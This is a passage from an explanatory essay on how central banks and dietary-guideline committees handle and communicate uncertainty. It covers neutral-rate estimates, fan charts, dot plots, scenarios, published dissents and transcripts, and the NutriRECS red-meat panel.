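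Such a rule also ignores useful information. If unemployment settles at 10% while inflation is on target, the rule leaves the policy rate unchanged. High unemployment should eventually lower inflation and trigger a cut, but that could take years if inflation barely responds to unemployment. The rule also starts from the previous rate, so an old mistake persists until it shows up in inflation or unemployment.

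A less drastic option is to keep using r* but smooth the estimates. The San Francisco Fed's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (2026) compares this with reacting to a volatile short-run estimate. If officials knew the true short-run rate, reacting to it would keep unemployment 0.2 points closer to its goal than using the smoothed measure would. In simulations with realistic measurement errors, the smoothed measure does better by less than 0.1 points and requires smaller movements in the policy rate. The simulations use the same model that produced the estimates, so they are a favourable test.

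### Feeling the way

Central banks more often move gradually and watch how the economy responds. At the Fed's Jackson Hole conference in August 2018, Jerome Powell compared r* and the NAIRU to the stars sailors navigate by, but called them "shifting stars" because economists kept revising their estimates of both. He contrasted the 1970s with the late 1990s, when Alan Greenspan held off raising rates although unemployment had fallen below most estimates of the NAIRU. Greenspan suspected that faster productivity growth had raised potential output, and inflation stayed low.

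This approach relies on inflation as a timely warning. Powell said that a central bank should act strongly despite its uncertainty in a severe crisis or when people are at risk of losing confidence that inflation will stay low. He also noted that before the two most recent recessions, dangerous excesses had appeared mainly in financial markets rather than in inflation.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives a recent example of setting rates without knowing the neutral level. In February the MPC voted 5–4 to hold Bank Rate at 3.75%, after lowering it by 1.5 points since August 2024. The committee expected to cut further, but said that uncertainty about the neutral level could justify going more slowly. If it doesn't know where neutral is, it can't be sure which cut will begin to stimulate the economy. But if neutral is well below the current rate, waiting holds back the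 economy, and the four members in the minority wanted to cut at once.

### Where neutral is in 2026

FOMC members publish estimates of the policy rate they expect in the long run, which includes 2% inflation. In December 2025 these ran from about 2.6% to 3.9%, with a median of 3%. That 1.3-point range is much narrower than the six-point statistical band for r*, but members study many of the same models, so their agreement is a poor measure of how much they know. The MPC does not publish equivalent estimates, but Bank of England officials have spoken of a neutral range of roughly 2% to 4%.

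Statistical estimates also differ. According to MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic*, the Holston-Laubach-Williams estimate made with the data available at the time was about 0.75% after inflation. Another model, described on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, gave 0.46% for the end of 2024. The San Francisco Fed's medium-run measure was about 1.5% in August 2026. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since the medium-run measure responds more to temporary conditions.

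In August 2026, before the Fed raised rates, the target range was 3.5 to 3.75%. The San Francisco Fed judged this somewhat stimulative. Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) reports that the range was about half a point above neutral by policymakers' own long-run estimates. The two comparisons differ in their inflation rates as well as their estimates of neutral. The San Francisco Fed subtracted current inflation of 3%, while the policymakers' estimates assume 2%. The table shows how far the middle of the target range was from neutral, in percentage points, under each combination of neutral estimate and inflation rate.

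| Estimate of r* | Subtracting 3% inflation | Subtracting 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers' long-run estimate, about 1.1% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| San Francisco Fed, about 1.5% | −0.9 | +0.1 |

Using an inflation rate of 3% instead of 2% changes the answer by a full percentage point, more than twice as much as switching between the two estimates of r*. Whether policy was loose or tight therefore depended mostly on whether people setting prices and borrowing money expected inflation to stay at 3% or return to 2%.

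### Whether AI has moved the stars

Officials also disagree about what artificial intelligence implies for interest rates. Before becoming Fed chairman, Kevin Warsh argued in late 2025 that AI would raise productivity and hold inflation down, allowing lower rates. Others at the Fed, including Michael Barr, a member of its board, have replied that heavy investment in AI and faster growth would probably raise r*.

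Both effects can occur together. Fiorentini and colleagues' estimate of *c* is about 1.1, so if AI raised trend growth by half a percentage point, r* would rise by about 0.55 points. If AI had also already raised potential output 2% above the official estimate, the true output gap would be two points lower, which alone would lower the Taylor rule's prescribed rate by one point. Together, the two effects would lower the prescribed rate by about 0.45 points. The second effect would fade as spending caught up with the extra capacity, but r* would stay higher for as long as growth did.

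Companies buy chips and build data centres before the resulting software makes other firms more productive, so AI can add to demand, and to inflation, before it adds to potential output. If the productivity gains came late or proved small, a committee that had cut rates early in expectation of them would repeat the mistake of the 1970s. But waiting for proof might keep rates too high for years. Productivity growth slowed in the late 1960s, yet official estimates of potential growth did not fall to 3% until 1979.

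## Telling the public how uncertain the forecast is

Central bankers know that their forecasts can miss by several percentage points and that they are guessing at the neutral rate, and they have to decide how much of this doubt to publish. Households and investors plan around official forecasts, so a single confident number can mislead them, but a forecast with too many caveats is useless for planning. Central banks have tried drawing a range of outcomes (the fan chart), showing each policymaker's view (the dot plot) and describing several possible futures (scenarios).

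### Fan charts

The Bank of England published its first fan chart in February 1996. Past inflation appears as a single line, which opens into shaded bands as the forecast extends into the future. For each future quarter, the Bank used a two-piece normal distribution, which joins halves of two bell curves at the peak. It had to choose a mode (the most likely outcome), a spread (how far wrong the forecast might be) and a skew (whether the risks lay mainly above or below the mode). The spread and skew together determine σ₁, the standard deviation of the lower half, and σ₂, that of the upper half. Then:

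probability of an outcome below the mode = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

average outcome = mode + 0.8 × (σ₂ − σ₁)

The invented example below compares two fans with the same central path.

| | No skew (σ₁ = σ₂ = 1.25) | Upward skew (σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely inflation rate | 2% | 2% |
| Average outcome | 2% | 2.4% |
| Chance of inflation below 1% | 21% | 13% |
| Chance of inflation above 3% | 21% | 30% |
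| Narrowest range with a 90% chance | −0.1% to 4.1% | 0.4% to 4.5% |

A newspaper would report a forecast of 2% in both cases. But with the upward skew, the governor is more than twice as likely to have to explain to the government why inflation is too high as why it is too low.

In the current version, the darkest band in the middle has a 30% chance of containing the outcome. Each pair of lighter bands around it, one above and one below, adds another 30%. If the typical error is one percentage point and there is no skew, the darkest band extends about 0.4 points either side of the centre, the next pair reaches 0.8 points and the palest pair reaches 1.6. Inflation is therefore as likely to end up in the palest bands as in the darkest one, but the palest bands cover twice the range. The Bank expects inflation to fall outside the fan the remaining 10% of the time.

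The bands depend on past forecast errors, which can be a poor guide to a new kind of shock. In 2022, inflation rose far above the fan the Bank had drawn in August 2021.

The centre of the fan is also harder to interpret than it looks, because it depends on the path that markets expect Bank Rate to follow. In November 2026, that path rose to 4.9% by the end of 2027, and the Bank of England assumed it when projecting inflation of 1.8% at the end of 2029. An experienced reader would infer that the market path was slightly higher than needed to meet the 2% target, but most people would see only a forecast of 1.8%.

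### Whether to keep the fan

Bernanke's 2024 review recommended that the Bank of England drop its fan charts. He thought that they had a weak conceptual basis, that the public paid them little attention, and that the Bank could convey the same information more directly. He also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and publish selected scenarios, which can describe a particular risk and show how policy might respond to it.

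In *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, an MPC member and not the economist behind the Taylor rule, defended the fan chart because it shows that the forecast is uncertain and can show whether the risks are lopsided. He thought its reputation had suffered because the central forecast and the skew were sometimes wrong, and because the Bank mixed statistics on past errors with ad hoc judgment. He also thought it lacked a companion tool for discussing extreme events. He argued that removing the chart would not remove the uncertainty and might suggest a precision that later errors would expose.

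Despite Bernanke's advice, the Bank's November 2026 report still contains fan charts. The Bank now calculates their width from forecast errors since 2004, leaving out the pandemic, and no longer uses skew to express the MPC's view of the risks. The charts therefore no longer mix statistics with judgment, but they also lack the lopsidedness that Taylor valued.

The scenarios in the same report show current risks that the fan chart now omits. For the end of 2027, the Bank of England projects inflation of 4.0% in its central case, 5.5% if energy prices rise again and 3.6% if demand weakens. The first scenario is 1.5 points above the central case and the second is 0.4 points below it, but the report gives no probability for either. Readers can get probabilities from the fan chart and current risks from the scenarios, but they cannot combine the two.

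Taylor also wants to replace the interest-rate path that the Bank takes from market prices. Those prices include a term premium, so the path they imply can be higher than the one investors expect. He argues that the Bank's recent forecasts therefore assumed policy that was too tight, and that forecasters then had to assume stronger demand to bring inflation back to 2%. That stronger demand did not appear. Sweden's Riksbank instead publishes a rate path produced by its own staff. People might read such a path as a promise, though Taylor points out that they already read the Bank's inflation forecast as a hint about rates.

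### Dot plots

Since 2012, the Fed has published policymakers' views of future rates four times a year. Each FOMC participant submits the policy rate they consider appropriate for the end of the current year, the end of each of the next few years, and the long run. The Fed plots the answers as dots without names.

Each dot in the Fed's chart is one policymaker's interest rate projection. The committee does not vote on the dots, and some come from regional Fed presidents who have no vote that year. The spread of the dots measures disagreement between policymakers, not how uncertain each one is. If all 19 chose 4%, every dot would sit at 4% even if each policymaker thought 3% or 5% almost as likely. In December 2020, nearly every dot for the end of 2022 was close to zero, but the Fed's actual target range by then was 4.25% to 4.5%.

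Policymakers also submit forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment, but readers cannot tell which forecast goes with which dot. Suppose one member expects 3% inflation and another 4%, and the two dots are at 3.6% and 4.1%. If the member who expects higher inflation also wants the higher rate, the two may disagree only about the economy. If that member wants the lower rate, they also disagree about how to respond to inflation. The published charts would be identical in both cases. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that Fed policymakers concede this flaw but credit the Fed's growing openness with helping investors understand its thinking.

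In June 2026, at his first meeting as chairman, Kevin Warsh declined to submit a dot but encouraged his colleagues to continue. He said his decision was consistent with his long-held views on the projections as currently structured. He has argued that such guidance ties policymakers to a path when the data are changing. A dot could also have put him publicly at odds with either President Trump, who had chosen him expecting rate cuts, or many of his colleagues, though his objection to the dots predates that difficulty.

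Saphir reports that one of the 18 dots for the end of 2026 was below the current range of 3.5 to 3.75%, eight were at it and nine were above it. Three of those nine implied a single quarter-point rise. The dots are usually summarised by their median, which in this case is the average of the ninth and tenth. Measured from the middle of each range, these were 3.625% and 3.875%, so the median was 3.75%, which no one had chosen. A dot from Warsh would have moved the median to 3.625% or 3.875%, and investors would have read it as a forecast of no change or of a rise. Warsh told reporters that his colleagues had submitted their dots in pencil, with big erasers. The FOMC raised rates three months later.

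Warsh also set up a task force on communications. Its outside members are Peter Fisher, a former New York Fed and Treasury official, Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank, and Mervyn King, who was the Bank of England's chief economist when it introduced the fan chart. Their job is to review how the Fed conveys its deliberations and decisions "amid uncertainty", according to MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's *Peter R. Fisher Named to Federal Reserve Communications Task Force* (2026). In June Warsh said he would not be surprised to have a new communications framework by the end of the year. The task forces had not reached conclusions by November 3, when the French economic institute OFCE discussed the Fed's reviews in *Les cinq travaux de Warsh* (2026).

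Warsh has changed the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar. The committee will devote one of its eight meetings in 2027 to long-term strategy, and he expects it to do the same with two in 2028. He anticipates no rate vote or policy statement at the 2027 strategy meeting, so the public will hear from the committee less often.

### Three scenarios and no forecast

In April 2026 the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had advised. War in the Middle East had disrupted oil and gas supplies, and the Bank published three scenarios without choosing any as its central forecast. It had left out the usual forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario.

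The scenarios differed mainly in energy prices and in second-round effects, which occur when workers and firms respond to higher inflation by raising wages and other prices. The table gives the main figures from the Bank of England.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price per barrel, peak and mid-2029 | $108, then $72 | $108, then $81 | $130, then $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
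| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Scenario A used market prices for future energy and assumed that households would cut spending more than usual, leaving workers and firms too weak to raise wages and prices. In Scenario B, energy prices fell more slowly and households behaved as they had in the past. In Scenario C, energy became much more expensive and people became less confident that inflation would stay low.

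All three scenarios assumed the same market path for Bank Rate, peaking at 4.2%. Scenario C therefore showed what might happen if the MPC did not react, so the 6.2% figure was not a prediction. In a simulation where the MPC did react, Bank Rate rose to about 5.25% by early 2027 and inflation peaked lower, but the economy was weaker.

The Bank gave no probabilities for the scenarios, though they greatly affect the average forecast. If C has a 5% chance and A and B share the rest equally, average inflation in mid-2027 is 3.2%. If C has a 30% chance, it is 3.8%. The April report placed C's energy prices in the "upper tail" of what options markets implied. Nearly two months later, Taylor put them at roughly the 95th percentile. That figure would have helped readers in April, but it is not a probability for the whole scenario, since C also required strong second-round effects.

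Because energy prices and second-round effects rose together from Scenario A to Scenario C, readers could not tell how much each contributed. Three settings for energy prices and three for second-round effects make nine possible paths, and the Bank had published three. Taylor filled in the other six. One of them, which he called Scenario T, used market energy prices and the Bank's usual judgment about second-round effects. The Bank would traditionally have published this path as its forecast.

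In the first year, inflation differs across the nine paths mostly because of energy prices. The strength of second-round effects matters mainly in the second and third years. For about twelve months, then, the MPC could learn little from inflation data about which view of wages and prices was right, although it had to set rates throughout.

Taylor accepted that extreme uncertainty was a key reason for leaving out the forecast. But he argued that scenarios can only supplement a forecast, because each one departs from a central case, and an error in that case carries over into all of them. If the Bank doesn't publish its central view, markets and commentators will supply their own. He also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, that people tend to assume the middle of three scenarios is the forecast.

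### The forecast returns

In July the Bank of England went back to publishing a central projection, with scenarios alongside it. Iran and the United States had announced a deal to end the fighting, and energy prices had fallen. The Bank expected inflation to peak at 3.2% around the turn of the year and to be 2.1% at the end of 2027.

The conflict then escalated again. By November the Bank projected inflation of 4.0% at the end of 2027, nearly two points higher than in July, and expected it to reach about 5% in the middle of that year. This was much closer to April's Scenario C than to A or B, even though oil was trading at around $108 a barrel, well below C's peak of $130. Anyone who had dismissed C as extreme in April or relied on July's central projection would have been poorly prepared.

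This does not prove that scenarios are better. The April scenarios covered mid-2027 inflation from 2.9% to 5.6%, and a range that wide will often include the later outlook. Without probabilities, nobody can say whether the Bank was right. A fan chart, unlike scenarios without probabilities, can be tested by counting how often inflation falls outside its 90% range. If that happens much more often than one time in ten, the bands are too narrow. The test takes many years because successive forecasts share the same shocks.

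### Grades that the Dietary Guidelines leave out

The advisory committee for the US Dietary Guidelines grades each conclusion from its evidence reviews as strong, moderate or limited, or says that it cannot assign a grade. The federal departments that publish the guidelines leave these grades out.

The committee that reported before the 2025–2030 edition of the dietary guidelines graded the evidence linking healthy overall eating patterns to less cardiovascular disease as strong, and the evidence linking ultra-processed food to greater body fat as limited. The edition recommends eating vegetables and whole grains and limiting highly processed foods, but does not indicate that the committee had rated the supporting evidence so differently.

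A practical reason for this is that a school cook needs to know what to serve. But other official health advice does include grades. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and preventive medicine, gives each recommendation a letter that combines its certainty with the size of the net benefit. It also has a grade for evidence too weak to support a recommendation either way. By law, most private insurers must cover services graded A or B without charge.

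A central bank's fan chart at least shows the uncertainty alongside the forecast. To learn how uncertain the evidence for a dietary recommendation is, a reader has to find the committee's report, which is hundreds of pages long, and work out which conclusions support that recommendation.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often worry that people will trust them less if they admit to doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, presented alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.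 These results favour a fan chart's bands over a vague warning that the outlook is uncertain. However, the experiments dealt mainly with estimates of existing facts, and people may react differently to doubts about a forecast or about advice.

Low evidence grades more clearly reduce trust. In 2021 Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans graphics about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People who read that the quality of the evidence was low trusted the information less than people who saw no rating, by 0.25 standard deviations. This means that the average person who saw the low rating trusted it less than about 60% of those who saw no rating did. People who saw the low rating also thought eye protection was less effective, by 0.19 standard deviations.

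People who saw a "high" rating responded much like those who saw none. Readers apparently assume that official evidence is good unless told otherwise, so leaving out a low grade gives them a false impression. The lower trust found in Schneider's experiment may simply be the right response to weak evidence. That doesn't help a health department that wants people to follow its advice, but it is a reason to measure whether trust matches the quality of the evidence instead of trying to maximise trust.

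John Kerr and colleagues found a similar tension in 2022. British participants read either a persuasive message about nuclear power or a balanced one that disclosed risks and uncertainties. They rated the balanced message as more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly. In a parallel experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, participants trusted the two messages equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated after reading either one.

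Central banks have a further reason to prefer a single number. Their forecasts are partly meant to coordinate expectations, because inflation is more likely to be 2% if everyone setting prices expects 2%. Ryan Rholes and Luba Petersen (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants' expectations helped determine inflation. When the simulated central bank published a single projected path, participants disagreed less and forecast more accurately. Adding bands of uncertainty weakened these benefits and made the projections less credible. But the experiment could not show how a miss as large as that of 2022 affects a real central bank's credibility.

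Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) studied forecast errors using weather forecasts. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. As the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act on them, but including probabilities reduced this effect. Participants did best with both a probability and a recommendation, a combination the Dietary Guidelines could offer by printing the committee's evidence grades beside the advice. However, road managers can check a forecast the next morning. The Bank's readers must wait up to three years, and someone who changes diet to prevent a heart attack may never find out whether it worked.

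## Publishing disagreement within expert committees

Officials can also convey doubt by publishing how the experts were divided. Anyone planning around a rate decision benefits from knowing that it passed by one vote and could easily have gone the other way. Central banks differ in how much disagreement they disclose, while dietary committees usually publish only what all their members have agreed on.

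### Three central banks

The table compares the MPC and the FOMC with the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area.

| | MPC | FOMC | ECB Governing Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | All 9 members | 12 of 19 participants | 21 of 27 members, in rotation |
| Votes | Named, with the decision | Named, with the decision | Secret |
| Reasons | A paragraph from each member, with the decision | A summary without names, three weeks later | A summary without names, about four weeks later |
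| Full record of the meeting | After 8 years, for the decision meeting only | After 5 years | After 30 years |

The ECB keeps votes secret because most of its Council members are governors of national central banks. If votes were public, a governor could face pressure at home for supporting a rate that suited the euro area but hurt their own country. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether governors vote for their national interests. The secrecy is incomplete, because the ECB's president often describes how broad the support was and dissenters sometimes identify themselves, as Robert Holzmann of Austria did after opposing the June 2024 rate cut.

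### What the MPC's statements add

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee began publishing paragraphs from individual members in November 2025, according to Davis (2025) in *BoE Review*. Three months later, the committee voted 5–4 to hold Bank Rate at 3.75% rather than cut it. The members' statements in *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (Bank of England, 2026) also reveal a division within the majority. Megan Greene, Clare Lombardelli and Huw Pill wanted to keep policy tight for longer in case inflation persisted, while Andrew Bailey, the governor, and Catherine Mann were close to supporting a cut.

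The statements also show why members disagreed. Pill thought that wage bargaining had changed, and he drew different conclusions from the staff analysis that most members relied on. This is a case of model uncertainty. Dave Ramsden and Alan Taylor put the neutral rate at about 3%, which made the current rate restrictive, while Greene thought policy was not materially restrictive. Members also had different loss functions. Greene thought it would be worse to cut rates and then find that inflation persisted, while Swati Dhingra thought the greater danger was keeping rates too high when demand for workers was weak. Members could still disagree about which mistake is worse even if new data settled the dispute over wages.

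Close votes also draw attention to whoever holds the balance. Before the November 2025 meeting, Davis titled a preview "It's All About Bailey".

### How the FOMC limits dissent

Fed chairs traditionally seek a decision that nearly everyone can accept. Laurence Meyer, a Fed governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote in a memoir that it was as if the boardroom had two red chairs for dissenters, and nobody else could dissent once both were taken. In transcripts from Alan Greenspan's time as chairman, the economist Ellen Meade found that members voiced disagreement over interest rates about 30% of the time but cast fewer than 10% of their votes against the decision.

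That restraint has weakened under Kevin Warsh, who said he wanted a "good family fight". In July 2026, at his second meeting as chairman, the committee voted 9–3 to hold rates. Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, the presidents of the Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas Reserve Banks, wanted a quarter-point rise, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*. *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (Burns, 2026) reports that no Fed leader since the 1970s had faced so much opposition so early. Jerome Powell faced no dissent until his eleventh meeting.

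The two dissenters in October's 10–2 vote were Hammack and Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board of governors. *Fed holds rates steady as a governor and president dissent together* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a governor and a Reserve Bank president had not dissented on the same side since October 1992. At the 1992 meeting, one such pair wanted an immediate cut, and another pair dissented in the opposite direction. Governors have seldom dissented since the mid-1990s, so Cook's vote surprised observers more than Hammack's did.

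Even so, votes understate disagreement at the Fed. According to the October minutes, quoted in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026), "some" participants favoured a rise, and a few who supported holding rates thought it was a close call. Seven of the 19 participants had no vote, and the minutes identify participants only in the record of the vote. Kashkari and Logan, who had dissented in July, voted to hold in October. Readers can't tell whether the September rise had satisfied them or they still wanted more but chose not to dissent.

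Officials' public statements supply some of the information missing from the minutes. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that Christopher Waller, a governor who had voted to hold rates in October, said on television in November that the Fed should raise them by half a point in December. The minutes suggested that one other official thought a half-point rise worth considering, but did not identify that person or indicate whether they had a vote.

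### Whether split votes predict later rates

If dissenters often favor a change before their colleagues do, their votes should help predict later decisions. Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal tested this in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy* (2012), using records from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and Britain. For each meeting, they subtracted the rate the bank set from the average of the rates members voted for. If three of nine members want a rate a quarter of a point higher than the one chosen, the result is 3/9 × 0.25, or about +0.08 points. In all five countries, this difference helped predict later policy, even after they accounted for financial markets' expectations. They concluded that central banks should publish their voting records.

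The Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025) reports that the MPC voted 5–4 to hold Bank Rate, and its *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025* (2025) reports a 5–4 vote to cut it. In April 2026 the MPC voted 8–1 to hold. By September three members wanted an immediate quarter-point rise, according to *Bank Rate held at 3.75% in the UK* (Nordqvist, 2026). The table applies the measure to five split votes, giving the average preferred rate minus the rate set, in percentage points.

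| Meeting | Decision | What the minority wanted | Average minus rate set | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, November 2025 | Hold at 4% | Four for 3.75% | −0.11 | Cut, December 2025 |
| MPC, December 2025 | Cut to 3.75% | Four for 4% | +0.11 | Rise, November 2026 |
| MPC, February 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | Four for 3.5% | −0.11 | Rise, November 2026 |
| FOMC, July 2026 | Hold at 3.5–3.75% | Three for a quarter-point rise | +0.06 | Rise, September 2026 |
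| MPC, September 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | Three for 4% | +0.08 | Rise, November 2026 |

The measure had the right sign four times out of five, but one of those successes was luck. The members who opposed the December 2025 cut were not predicting the war that raised energy prices and led to higher rates eleven months later. The same war made February's signal wrong. A split vote shows which way a committee is leaning given what it knows at the time, so it predicts best when nothing major happens before the next decision.

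In September, the MPC's statements pointed more strongly to a rise than its votes did. ActionForex's *BoE Held Rates on 6-3 Vote* (2026) reports that four of the six members who voted to hold indicated that the case for a rise was building. Including the three dissenters, seven of the nine members either wanted a rise or saw the case for one building. In November the committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate to 4%, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). Mann, the only dissenter, wanted 4.25%, according to Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026). Nine months earlier, Mann had been close to voting for a cut.

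An earlier version of *Central Banks’ Voting Records and Future Policy* simulates a committee whose votes are informative only if members have imperfect information about the right rate and vote independently enough of one another. To see why independence matters, suppose that one of two interest rates is correct, both seem equally likely beforehand, and each of nine members has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right 73% of the time. Each vote for a rate multiplies the odds that it is correct by 1.5, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. A rate that wins 5–4 therefore has a 60% chance of being correct, compared with 94% for one that wins 8–1 and 97% for one that wins 9–0.

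But if a committee discourages dissent and eight members simply follow the chair, a 9–0 vote is right only 60% of the time, no more often than a 5–4 vote among independent members. Real committees fall between these two cases, since members read the same staff forecasts and tend to make the same mistakes. The calculation also assumes that there is a correct answer. When Greene and Dhingra disagree about which error would be worse, the committee can still decide by vote, but the result doesn't show who is right.

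### What happened when the Fed published its transcripts

Publishing votes is different from publishing the debate before them. The Fed taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and most FOMC members believed nobody kept a lasting record. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, they learned that the Fed had kept typed transcripts since 1976. It soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Members who had not expected their earlier remarks to be published could not have adjusted them for outside readers, so researchers can compare meetings before and after the change to study how publication affects debate.

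In a 2008 study, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage read transcripts from Greenspan's chairmanship and recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with the interest rate he proposed. Members did so less often after 1993. This supports Greenspan's warning to Congress that publication would inhibit debate, though it is hard to rule out that members simply agreed with him more often in those years.

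In a 2018 paper, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat expected publication to have two opposite effects. Members might prepare better because outsiders would eventually judge their work, but they might also avoid saying anything unusual for fear of looking foolish. Both effects should be stronger for newer members, who still had reputations to build, so the researchers compared how newcomers' behaviour changed after 1993 with how veterans' did. A shift in the economy would affect what both groups talked about, so the comparison largely removes that influence.

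They used a computer program to sort the words of every Greenspan-era meeting into topics, and found both effects. When members described the economy, newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures than before, relative to veterans. In the policy debate that followed, newcomers participated less and stayed closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. To see which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues said later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, which suggests that better preparation outweighed conformity.

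The two studies are compatible, because a member can arrive with better evidence and still be less willing to contradict the chairman. But influence over topics is an indirect measure of good debate, and neither study shows whether interest rate decisions improved. Both studies also examine the effect of publishing transcripts. The FOMC already published its votes before 1993, so the results are weak evidence about whether naming dissenters makes members conform.

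Kevin Warsh weighed this evidence in his 2014 review of the MPC's transparency for the Bank of England. He recommended that the Bank wait eight years and then publish transcripts of the meeting at which members explain their votes, but keep the earlier discussions private so that members could test ideas and change their minds. The Bank followed this recommendation. The paragraphs it now publishes are prepared explanations, so they are clearer than a transcript but reveal less about how a member reached a view.

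### An 11–3 split over red meat

The advisory committee for the US Dietary Guidelines reports its agreed conclusions without a vote count. Three senators published their reservations in the 1977 dietary goals, but they were politicians, and no scientific committee has regularly done the same.

An exception came in October 2019, when the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published recommendations on red and processed meat from NutriRECS, a group with no government role. Its panel of 14 included nutrition researchers, specialists in research methods, doctors and three members of the public. After commissioning systematic reviews, the panel found that eating three fewer servings of meat a week might slightly reduce the risk of heart disease, cancer and diabetes, but rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Another review found that meat eaters enjoy meat and are reluctant to give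 it up.

A panel using GRADE voted 11 to 3 to recommend that adults continue eating as much red and processed meat as they currently did, rather than eat less. It published this count and labelled its recommendation weak. The minority also wanted a weak recommendation. GRADE has four positions on any change: strongly for, weakly for, weakly against and strongly against. The two sides had therefore reached adjacent positions on the scale from the same evidence.

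The public argument was much more polarised. Before publication, a group of prominent nutrition scientists and doctors asked the journal to withhold the papers. The journal's editor, Christine Laine, received about 2,000 emails in half an hour, most apparently sent by a bot. A doctors' group that promotes plant-based diets petitioned the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. Critics pointed out that the panel's leader, Bradley Johnston, had led an earlier study of sugar guidelines with funding from a food-industry group. The journal later corrected Johnston's disclosure to add a grant from Texas A&M AgriLife Research, an agency with ties to the beef industry.

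Critics also had a substantial objection to the panel's approach, which considered what an individual would gain from eating less meat but left out the effects on the environment and animal welfare. Under the prevention paradox, a small benefit to each person can add up to a large one across a population, so the panel's advice could be reasonable for an individual but still wrong for a government planning school meals.

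Publishing the split did not blur the panel's message or calm the reaction to it. Readers saw headlines saying that they did not need to cut down on meat, and few people outside the field noticed that three of the fourteen panellists disagreed. The panel published the count without a separate statement from the minority, so readers could not tell whether the three trusted the evidence more, valued small benefits more highly or gave less weight to the pleasure of eating meat. The MPC's paragraphs include this kind of explanation.

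### Dissent from outside

In January 2026 the dispute over the new Dietary Guidelines was between the advisory committee and the departments. The Center for Science in the Public Interest responded to the official 2025–2030 edition with alternative guidelines based on the committee's scientific report. Like the committee's report, these favour beans, peas and lentils as sources of protein, and low-fat over full-fat dairy.

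This gave readers a complete alternative to compare with the official advice, which is more than most dissenting votes provide. But it is a campaign group's interpretation of the committee's report, and the committee's 20 members did not vote on it. School kitchens can't adopt it in place of the official standards. An MPC dissenter works from the same briefings as the majority, must explain the vote to Parliament if asked, and votes again within weeks. An outside group can argue for its preferred advice without having to persuade colleagues or take responsibility for the results.

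The advisory committee could publish its disagreements by printing a vote and a short minority statement beside each graded conclusion. Because it disbands after reporting, readers could not use its splits to predict its next decision, as they can with the MPC's. The splits would still show the departments which conclusions depended on a narrow majority, and an outvoted scientist would not have to choose between signing the report and resigning.

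Lobbying is a more serious objection than confusion. A food company needs only one dissenting scientist to claim that experts disagree, and a list of names would show it whom to cultivate and whom to nominate for the next committee. Central bankers face similar pressure from politicians. President Trump, who has pressed the Fed for lower rates, has tried to fire Cook, though the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that Cook could stay while the case continues. Four months later Cook voted publicly for a higher rate. Long terms and full-time salaries help central bankers withstand such pressure. The advisory committee's members are unpaid, and many depend on research grants, so publishing the count and the minority's reasons without names would suit them better. But readers could not then check a dissenter's funding, which was one of the first things critics looked into after the NutriRECS vote.

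## Revising the US Dietary Guidelines every five years

The National Nutrition Monitoring and Related Research Act of 1990 requires the guidelines to be revised every five years, so a scientist outvoted on the advisory committee can expect a later committee to reopen the question. This timetable has led the departments to withdraw advice that the evidence no longer supported. In January 2026, it also gave a new administration the occasion to replace the scientific review that its predecessor had commissioned.

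### From questions to a published edition

The departments used to appoint the committee first and let it choose the questions. Since the 2020–2025 edition, they have set the questions before looking for scientists with the right expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service. For the 2025–2030 edition, this took a year and drew more than 1,400 public comments. The committee's 20 members first met in February 2023.

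The committee uses three methods. In a systematic review, USDA staff follow a written protocol to find and assess the studies on a question, and the committee then grades the conclusion. Data analysis draws on national surveys of diet and disease. Food pattern modelling tests whether a combination of foods supplies enough nutrients within a calorie limit.

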